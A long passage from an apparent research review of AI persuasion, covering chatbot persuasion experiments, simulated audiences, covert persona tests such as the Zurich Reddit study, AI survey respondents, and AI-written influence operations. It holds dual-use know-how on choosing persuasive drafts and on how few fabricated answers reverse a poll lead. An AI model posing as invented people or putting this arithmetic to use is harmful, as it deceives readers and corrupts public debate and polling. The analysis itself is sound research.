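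The chatbots were most persuasive with people who opposed their candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections moved by up to 10, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The samples were about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably heard far less about that measure than about Trump, so new arguments could have more effect.

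Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. This evidence is weaker than the British results because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. They had also told the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, so emotional appeals were less common. Despite that instruction, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries.

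Vargiu and Nai compare the chatbots' effects with those of political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A 2-point move on a rating scale is not a 2-point change in the vote, so this comparison may overstate how persuasive the chatbots are. Chen and colleagues add that the advertising figures in Lin's study come from earlier experiments with different participants. Participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and few voters would choose to talk to a chatbot on those terms.

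### Tests in 2026

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to rely on facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive but made no clear difference when they averaged over four models. Chatbots with the instruction moved support for in-state tuition by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for those without it. For the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 with the instruction and 13.3 without it.

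Newer models may already supply so many facts that asking for more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the British persuasion prompt with a newer model on 60 of the same political positions and counted 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the original experiments. The comparison was not controlled, but the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase.

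*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) again found a link between claims and persuasion. Models competed against crowd workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. After coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

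The researchers closed the gap by limiting the AI's speed and message length. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This restriction cut words as well as claims, so the result doesn't show that the drop in claims alone closed the gap. In a separate analysis, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

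Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A more basic objection is that such conversations may be rare. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

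The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would have shifted support in a ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, and the share reached 60 per cent only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

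Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the covert arguments affected only the 60 per cent who saw one, the average effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were brief by design and appeared in an average of two or three conversations per person. A few brief remarks seem to persuade people much less than ten minutes of argument does, even when the remarks come from an assistant they have used for weeks.

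### What carries over to short posts

Nearly all of these results come from conversations, whereas most persona text is a post, comment or letter. In a conversation, the model can answer objections as they come up and add facts over many turns. GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a slightly larger difference than for GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect that using a larger model increases persuasion less in single messages than in conversations.

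The propane paragraph has room for perhaps three or four claims, all about one woman's house and winter, and readers cannot look them up. Accuracy measures based on checkable facts would therefore miss that the woman does not exist. The restricted AI in the 2026 experiments gives a rough idea of the drawbacks of brevity. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but they also found it more human, which may matter more for a sock puppet.

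There is also little sign that personal stories make up for a lack of facts. Human persuaders in those experiments said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, even though the persuaders chose their own approach and good storytellers may therefore have told more stories.

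Choosing among drafts is the method most likely to carry over to persona text, because it works on any text that someone can score. But if the scores come from a reward model trained on conversations about public policy, they could be much less accurate for a forum post in a resident's voice.

### What selection can gain

A simple formula shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose a model writes *k* drafts whose true persuasive effects vary around an average with a standard deviation of *s* points. A scoring method ranks them, and its scores have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. If scores and effects both follow a normal distribution, the draft with the highest score beats the average draft by

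expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*(*k*),

where *m*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The top draft's score will be about *m*(*k*) standard deviations above average. Since the score is only partly right, the draft's true effect is above average by only a fraction *r* of that distance, and *s* converts the result into points.

For ten drafts, *m*(*k*) is about 1.54. If the true effects have a spread of 1 point and the correlation is 0.3, the gain is

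0.3 × 1 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46 points.

With the spread held at 1 point, other numbers of drafts and other correlations give these gains:

| Drafts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 3.24 |

A poor score limits the gain no matter how many drafts the model writes. Choosing from a thousand drafts with a correlation of 0.3 gains less than choosing from ten with a correlation of 0.7. The spread matters just as much. If post-training makes ten versions of the propane paragraph nearly identical, *s* is close to zero, and choosing among them gains little even with a perfect score.

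The reward model in the British experiments gained more than 0.46 points with open models partly because it made a new choice at every turn, whereas someone selecting a single post chooses only once.

Campaigns that take the scores at face value will also overestimate the advantage of the highest-scoring draft. If the predicted effects vary as much as the true effects and correlate with them at *r* = 0.3, the top-rated of ten drafts will score 1.54 points above average, but its true advantage will be 0.46 points, about a third as large.

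### Simulated audiences

A campaign without a reward model can instead test its drafts on synthetic respondents. One set of personas then writes the messages and another judges them, which combines the two main uses of persona text. The surveys in which synthetic respondents did badly asked about people's existing opinions. Testing messages is harder because it requires predicting how a message will change those opinions.

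*Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his colleagues, considers when parties should rely on simulated audiences. In an interview for Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli advises against using simulated focus groups to find out how voters understand politics, because much of the meaning in a real group comes from its silences and embarrassment. For deciding what a party should do, the advice depends on the stakes and on how closely the personas match real voters. A party might use a simulated group for internal brainstorming, but shouldn't rely on one to decide whether to enter an alliance.

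Novelli considers personas invented by a chatbot the least reliable, because they tend towards average behaviour and leave out the unusual people who often change other people's minds. Digital twins are supposed to be the most accurate but raise legal problems, so Novelli prefers synthetic populations that match only the distribution of traits. The ranking sensibly reflects how much information each method uses, but it is a less reliable guide to accuracy, because the twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* did only slightly better than a model with no personal information.

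*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found that digital twins, which are models prompted to imitate specific people, did no better at imitating how those people change their minds. In the original experiment, people rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants and took the models through the same steps.

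The models changed their answers more than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. Eleven of the 12 models followed the group's opinion more closely than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. These personas would probably exaggerate the effect of any message that implies widespread agreement. A campaign that used them to test complaints from forty fake residents about the gas appliance rule could conclude that astroturfing works much better than it does.

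Loaded language produces another distortion by widening the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning personas. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small open models rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse real tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The personas' ratings were 0.08 points apart on the plain tweets and 1.02 points apart on the others, because the left-leaning personas rated the latter lower and the right-leaning ones did not. In extracts from news articles, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.52 points.

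The experiment included no human readers, and Antelmi and colleagues say that endorsement is not belief change, so it gives a campaign no grounds to conclude that name-calling does no harm with conservatives. The tweets with loaded language may also have taken different sides from the plain ones, in which case the personas were partly reacting to the position. Real conservatives can react badly to a message written for a stereotype of them, as Reinero and colleagues found with climate appeals.

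Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only leading commercial model in the study, scored highest on both measures. Simulated audiences contain too few voters who disagree with their party on one issue, and these are often the voters a campaign most wants to reach.

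The usual remedies, such as more random word choice or longer life stories, mostly made the personas inconsistent. With one model, simulated respondents who answered the same questions twice, without reading any message in between, changed their answers about twice as much as real people did over ten days. A campaign that counted how many personas changed their minds after reading a leaflet would therefore include many who would have changed their answers anyway. Bang and colleagues' method gives each persona stable views that depart from its party's line, which made the answers more realistic. It only partly improved the results on framing effects, the shifts in opinion that occur when a survey presents the same issue differently. Of everything the study measured, these effects are the closest to a reaction to a message.

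None of these studies measures *r* in the selection formula, the correlation between a simulated audience's scores and the real effects of competing messages. Personas could misjudge every message's effect by the same amount and still rank the messages correctly. Testing a few dozen messages on both personas and a randomised human sample would be enough to measure *r* for one subject and one model.

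Until then, a comparison with real readers shows how good the personas would have to be. Suppose attitudes vary between readers with a standard deviation of 20 points, after allowing for their earlier views, and that the true effects of the drafts have a spread of 1 point. Testing each draft on *n* people gives scores with a correlation of

*r* = 1/√(1 + 400/*n*)

with the true effects. Forty readers per draft are enough for a correlation of 0.3, and 400 readers raise it to about 0.7. A simulated audience with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore save a campaign with ten drafts a survey of 400 people, which most campaigns can afford. It could be more useful for narrowing a hundred drafts down to ten before a human test.

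Without testing messages on people, a campaign may not notice that its personas prefer the wrong one. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, told Karpas that if political leaders use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat the results to the public, people may adjust their views to match opinions that nobody originally held.

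## Tests that placed fabricated people among real ones

Some researchers have tested personas written by language models on officials and forum members who expected real people and did not know they were in a study. Another researcher built an artificial respondent to test whether surveys could screen it out.

### Comments and letters to officials

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested a US government website that was collecting public comments on Idaho's proposed changes to its version of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and stopped once they outnumbered everyone else's. They made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments on the site before Weiss withdrew them. According to Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from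 Human Submissions* (2019), people who tried to tell some of these comments from real ones did no better than guessing.

The test exposed a weakness that real campaigns aimed at regulators have also exploited. Because Weiss withdrew the comments, it doesn't show whether they would have affected the decision. Officials are supposed to consider the arguments in comments rather than count how many comments make them, so a thousand versions of one argument should carry little more weight than one. Invented experiences are harder to discount, because an official who reads that a family depends on propane to keep its pipes from freezing may treat this as evidence of how a rule would work in practice.

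In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators for *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). The emails covered six issues, including gun control, health care and education. People wrote some of them and GPT-3 wrote the others. Legislators' offices answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant, but GPT-3's emails still received replies about 89 per cent as often as the human-written ones. On three of the six issues, there was no clear difference.

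The constituents in both groups were fictional, so the experiment compares two ways of inventing constituents rather than invented constituents with real ones. A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter, because staff may send a standard answer to a message they doubt, and it is no evidence of how the legislator will vote. The experiment also burdened staff, who, at those response rates, sent roughly 5,000 replies to people who did not exist.

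### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known covert test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they can award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The team summarised the results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

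Many of the accounts posed as people with a particular identity or experience. The forum's moderators listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The supposed author claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity in 43 per cent of them. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels.

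Chance decided which of three kinds of reply each post received. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. The draft reports these results:

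| Source of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The comparison with human users is less reliable than it appears in the table. Every post in the experiment received an AI reply, so posts were not randomly assigned to a human or an AI. The human figure also averages everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who presumably put in little effort. A comparison with individual users is more informative. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99 per cent of users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, and than 98 per cent of those who also had at least 30 earlier deltas.

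The team replied to 1,061 posts but discarded the more than half that were later deleted, which left 478. If people tend to delete posts after unproductive discussions, the remaining posts make the replies look more successful than they were. Assuming the three groups were about the same size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the success rate would be 70/1,061, or 6.6 per cent. That is still more than twice the human rate, although the human rate might also fall if it included deleted posts.

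Counting deltas also tends to overstate persuasion, because people on this forum have asked others to change their minds and can award a delta for a point that modifies their view without reversing it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the team did not control for bots and trolls or for how the forum's reward system works. Bots may therefore have awarded some of the deltas. No one asked the posters a month later whether they still held their new opinion.

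The experiment is the best-known field test of persona text, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the invented identities helped beyond the arguments themselves. The team did not assign the identities at random, and the released comments don't show which group each belonged to. Comparing replies that claim an identity with those that don't would be misleading, because the models presumably wrote as abuse survivors mainly in discussions of abuse.

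The results are clearer for personalisation, which the team did assign at random. Personalised replies did about 1 percentage point better than generic ones, well within the margin of error. This is consistent with the gain of less than half a point that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their British experiments. Profiling people without their knowledge, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, brought no measurable benefit. The model trained on successful comments did about half as well as the others. This also resembles the British results, where imitating persuasive conversations barely helped.

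According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but members who suspected it may have kept quiet or written privately to the moderators. The forum's rules limit what members may say about one another, and the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. This is consistent with the moderators' list, which names 13 accounts as still active, out of 33 in the released data.

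### Objections and the researchers' reply

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". It gave the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team told nobody on the forum about the study until it had finished collecting data, and it broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators say the team also replaced the values-based arguments it had described to the committee with personalised ones, without consulting the committee again.

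The team informed the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators asked the team to apologise and not to publish. The university replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members. Within days Reddit had banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Because the study was not published, the draft is still the main account of the results. Outsiders can read the comments but don't have the data needed to check the success rates.

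Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, said that manipulating people without their consent could not count as low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University questioned whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to other people. Fiesler's and Gilbert's comments appear in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

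The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that the study also wronged other researchers, who depend on public trust, and the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated. Members of those groups can be harmed even if they never read the comments, because a fictional Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter gives readers false evidence about what Black men think. Wang and colleagues found that a model's version of a group can also be closer to an outsider's idea of the group than to what its members say.

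The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) describes how the researchers defended the study on Reddit. They said people had to be unaware of the AI because a real manipulator would not announce it. They also said that a team member had reviewed every comment and that none argued for harmful positions. They have stayed anonymous, and one of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

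Their first point is reasonable, since a label on every comment would have changed what the experiment measured. But it justifies only hiding that a model wrote the text. The team could have posted plain arguments from accounts that claimed no personal history, and still tested whether unlabelled AI text changes minds. It could also have omitted the profiling. 404 Media reports that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The review of each comment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because reviewers approved a detailed account of a rape that never happened.

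In an interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained when researchers may go without consent. She said the risks should be no greater than those of daily life, the question should be impossible to answer by another method, and the knowledge should be worth the drawbacks. Researchers should also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they need the agreement of whoever is responsible for it, in this case the moderators. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study could not be called low-risk, but admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

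It is less clear whether another method could have answered the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Researchers can use a copy to compare arguments, but not to find out whether the original poster would have changed their mind. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. The main result therefore added little, but evidence on whether anyone would notice the accounts was difficult to get in a laboratory.

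### What secrecy adds and what it costs

Covert tests can show how people behave when nothing has made them suspicious, whether anyone complains, and what a platform or government office does with text it has no particular reason to doubt. But without revealing the study, the Zurich team could not ask people how strongly they held a view, check that they were human, or interview them later. Experiments with consenting participants can do all of this, and can also compare a persona message with a plain one, which the Zurich team's Reddit experiment did not do.

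The damage from a covert test also depends on whether researchers can undo it. Weiss could remove the comments from the government's records. Kreps and Kriner could not restore the time staff spent, but answering letters from strangers is part of a legislator's job. The Zurich team's accounts discussed sexual violence with people who may have confided in them, believing they were talking to a fellow survivor, and learning the truth afterwards could also distress those people. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit study "felt a lot more personal" than Facebook's covert experiment in 2012, which changed the mix of positive and negative posts that users saw for a week.

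Some studies tell participants only part of what will happen. The voters in Velez and colleagues' study, for example, agreed to use a chatbot without knowing that it would argue with some of them. A forum could similarly ask for volunteers who agree that, at some point over the next six months, a few of the accounts replying to them will be artificial. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's first article proposed something similar, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details.

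Volunteers would be more alert than usual, so this design would underestimate how easily fake accounts pass as real. Researchers could measure part of this problem by counting how often volunteers accuse real people of being artificial. If volunteers suspected 30 per cent of the artificial accounts and 25 per cent of the human ones, they would hardly be able to tell the two apart. The volunteers would also report suspicions that people did not voice in public, which the Zurich team had no record of.

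### An artificial survey respondent

A researcher who also writes the survey can test, without deceiving anyone, whether a fabricated person can get through it. Westwood (2025) tested an automated respondent this way in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in *PNAS*. A language model answered as people with randomly drawn ages, incomes, education levels and other traits. It passed all but ten of 6,000 attention checks (99.8 per cent), which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

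The answers were also consistent with each persona's life. Personas under 25 had 0.2 children on average, compared with about two for those aged 35 to 44. Personas over 65 reported spending no time at their children's sports events, since their children would have grown up. When Westwood instructed the respondent to favour Republicans, the share choosing a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent; with an instruction to favour Democrats, it fell to 1 per cent. The personas' stated party membership hardly changed, so a pollster checking only the sample's make-up would not see the bias.

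Each set of answers in Westwood's study only had to look reasonable to a researcher, not reproduce the opinions of a population. This is much easier than silicon sampling, and the faults that make synthetic respondents poor estimates of public opinion matter less. For example, a persona whose views are too typical of Republicans is a bad guide to what real Republicans think, but its answers would not stand out in a survey dataset. The synthetic respondent did show too much knowledge on some questions, such as by correctly naming three-quarters of the US state capitals.

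### How few answers can reverse a lead

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate at 48 per cent and the other at 52. The first has 720 supporters in the sample and the second has 780, a difference of 60. If someone adds 61 fabricated answers for the first candidate, the count becomes 781 to 780 and the lead changes hands. The fabricated answers make up

61/1,561 = 3.9 per cent

of the enlarged sample. In general, for a poll of *n* people with a lead of *g* (0.04 in this example), reversing the lead takes just over *g* × *n* answers, a share of about *g*/(1 + *g*) of the new total. If the pollster stops at 1,500 interviews and the fabricated answers take the place of real ones, 58 are enough.

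Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fabricated answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. At the average sample size, they correspond to leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points, which a careful reader of polls would not have treated as decisive. Moving the false result outside the margin of error would have required between 55 and 97 fabricated answers.

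Averaging several polls provides only limited protection. In another of Westwood's simulations, someone adds fewer than 30 biased answers to each of five polls in a series of ten. That is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie, and no single poll stands out.

These examples assume that every fabricated answer favours the same candidate. Most people who fake survey answers want the payment and have no reason to prefer either side. If the 61 answers split evenly, the second candidate's lead shrinks only from 4 points to 3.8. The effect on rare opinions is much larger. If 15 of the 1,500 real respondents support political violence, the true figure is 1 per cent. Adding 61 fabricated respondents who say yes half the time raises the poll's figure to almost 3 per cent, which can lead to alarming headlines about extremists.

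### How common AI answers are

Westwood's test shows that an automated respondent can pass, but it does not show that many are taking surveys. Researchers have since published very different estimates of how common AI answers are, partly because they count different things. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes full delegation, where software completes the survey, from partial mediation, where a person uses a chatbot for some answers.

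Most estimates of full delegation are low. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* distinguishes evidence of what such agents can do from evidence that people use them on a large scale. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of the survey recruitment company Prolific, describes a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Outside Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, agents made up 1 per cent of participants or less. Prolific's staff did the research, and the company benefits when customers trust online surveys. In a separate check, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detection method caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

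A check of that size cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4 per cent, so some of the few agents that Prolific detected could have been people. More importantly, the researchers chose the AI tools used in the check, and someone who wanted to go unnoticed could use a different one.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took them in person. The tests separated verified humans from three agents, but inattentive or dishonest humans may fail them more often online than in person, so the online figures could include many careless people.

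Estimates of partial AI help vary even more. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw evidently AI-written answers in up to 45 per cent of submissions. Some participants had pasted in phrases such as "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do". In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found AI help in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Their surveys had only 250 participants in total, none of whom used an autonomous agent.

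Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 712,930 survey submissions to the ChatGPT histories of the 408 Prolific workers who made them, so they did not have to rely on detection tools or confessions. All the workers used the chatbot at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, with no clear increase in more than three years, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Yet 68 per cent of the workers had used it on at least one submission. This helps explain why the estimates disagree, since asking people whether they have ever used AI will give a much higher number than counting affected answers.

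The figure is a limited measure of fraud. The workers chose to share their chat histories, which someone running dozens of fake accounts would be unlikely to do. Three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. The data come from only one platform, a relatively good one, and an average over more than 127,000 studies could hide an attack on a single poll. At this rate, ordinary AI help would affect about 15 answers in a sample of 1,500, too few to reverse a four-point lead even if they all favoured the same side.

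The workers risked little by using AI, because researchers approved and paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short exact answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not examine.

Sehgal and colleagues also describe a continuing dispute over whether contamination is substantial. Rothschild and colleagues questioned Westwood's evidence that it is, while Westwood and Frederick defended that evidence in *PNAS* and estimated that AI help in 4.4 per cent of answers could inflate one result by 2.3 percentage points. The 4.4 per cent rate is more than four times what Sehgal and colleagues observed. The two sides partly answer different questions. Westwood's experiment shows how much damage a determined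 person could do, and the surveys of platforms show that few people seem to be trying, at least in ways researchers can detect.

### Why asking for a name and address made things worse

AI is a new source of bogus survey answers, which were already common. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen per cent gave an impossible or nearly impossible answer to at least one of four trap questions like these. Only about 1 per cent wrote an answer that was probably AI-generated, but this figure covers just text in an easily recognised style, and text from newer models may be harder to recognise.

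Mercer tested three ways of removing these respondents. One was to drop anyone who failed a trap question, and another was to use a commercial screening system. The third, which seems the most rigorous, was to ask for a name and address and keep only those who matched a record in a national file of registered voters. Forty-nine per cent of respondents agreed to give their details and 73 per cent of these matched, so the method kept only 36 per cent of the sample.

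Voter file matching left a worse sample. Before any screening, 7 per cent of respondents had said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign that they were not reading them. Trap questions reduced this to 1 per cent and the commercial system to 2 per cent, but voter file matching raised it to 12 per cent. The people who declined to give their details had been more careful, and only 3 per cent of them said yes that often. Many bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter. These may have been someone else's details, which a person lying for a reward has little reason to keep private.

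Removing bogus answers can also make a result less accurate. All three methods increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, and their false answers had partly offset a different error. A pollster who judged the methods only by the election result would have concluded that removing bogus answers made the data worse.

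### Why random samples are less exposed

These problems mainly affect opt-in surveys, because anyone can join them, often under several names. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* illustrates the incentive with five fake accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. Pew recruits people for its own surveys by mailing randomly selected home addresses. Each participant has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month.

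Cost would not deter a government or campaign that wanted to change a poll's result, but random selection would still make this difficult. Participants in a random sample can let a chatbot answer for them, and pollsters may not notice, but participants cannot get invitations sent to a thousand invented neighbours. Suppose a country has 100 million home addresses and a pollster writes to 20,000 of them to obtain 1,500 interviews. Someone who secretly controlled the post at 1,000 addresses would receive 0.2 invitations on average. They would have to control about 305,000 addresses to expect 61 invitations, the number needed to reverse a four-point lead.

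## Case reports: personas in covert influence campaigns

People who run covert campaigns rarely describe their methods in public, so most evidence comes from those who uncover the campaigns. AI companies can read what customers ask a model to write, social media platforms can see which accounts post it, and reporters sometimes obtain documents or talk to officials. One of the most detailed recent accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they don't show what a typical operation looks like.

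### How the Breakout Scale works

Investigators usually rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, proposed at the Brookings Institution in 2020. In Category One, content stays within a single community on a single platform. In Category Two, it usually appears on several platforms, but real people don't pick it up. Category Three requires some spread among real users, Category Four an appearance in established media, and Category Five amplification by a politician or other public figure. Category Six is for operations that lead to a change of policy or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

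If the woman with the propane stove is a sock puppet who posts only on the town's forum, the operation is in Category One. It reaches Category Two if she also posts on Facebook and X and nobody there responds, and Category Three if residents share her story in their own groups. It reaches Category Four if the county newspaper quotes her, Category Five if a state senator repeats the story, and Category Six if an agency withdraws the appliance rule because of it.

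The scale records the furthest point that content reached, not how many people saw it. A quotation in a newspaper with 500 readers ranks higher than a post that 50,000 people read on one forum. A rating also does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Fake newsrooms and crowds for hire

Anthropic's first report of this kind, in 2025, described an "influence-as-a-service" network that ran more than 100 personas for paying clients. The commercial networks in the 2026 report are larger. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and spread them.

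Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published them under the names of invented journalists. Anthropic lists writing and rewriting articles as the two main uses of the model, so people or other software may have written the comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

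According to Anthropic, the network's politics changed with whoever was paying, but the company could not confirm who the clients were. The best clue to their identity is the network's coverage of the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. The network's 318 articles on Congo typically supported the Congolese government. But these made up less than 4 per cent of the total, and much of the rest may have served to make the sites look like real newsrooms or rank higher in search results.

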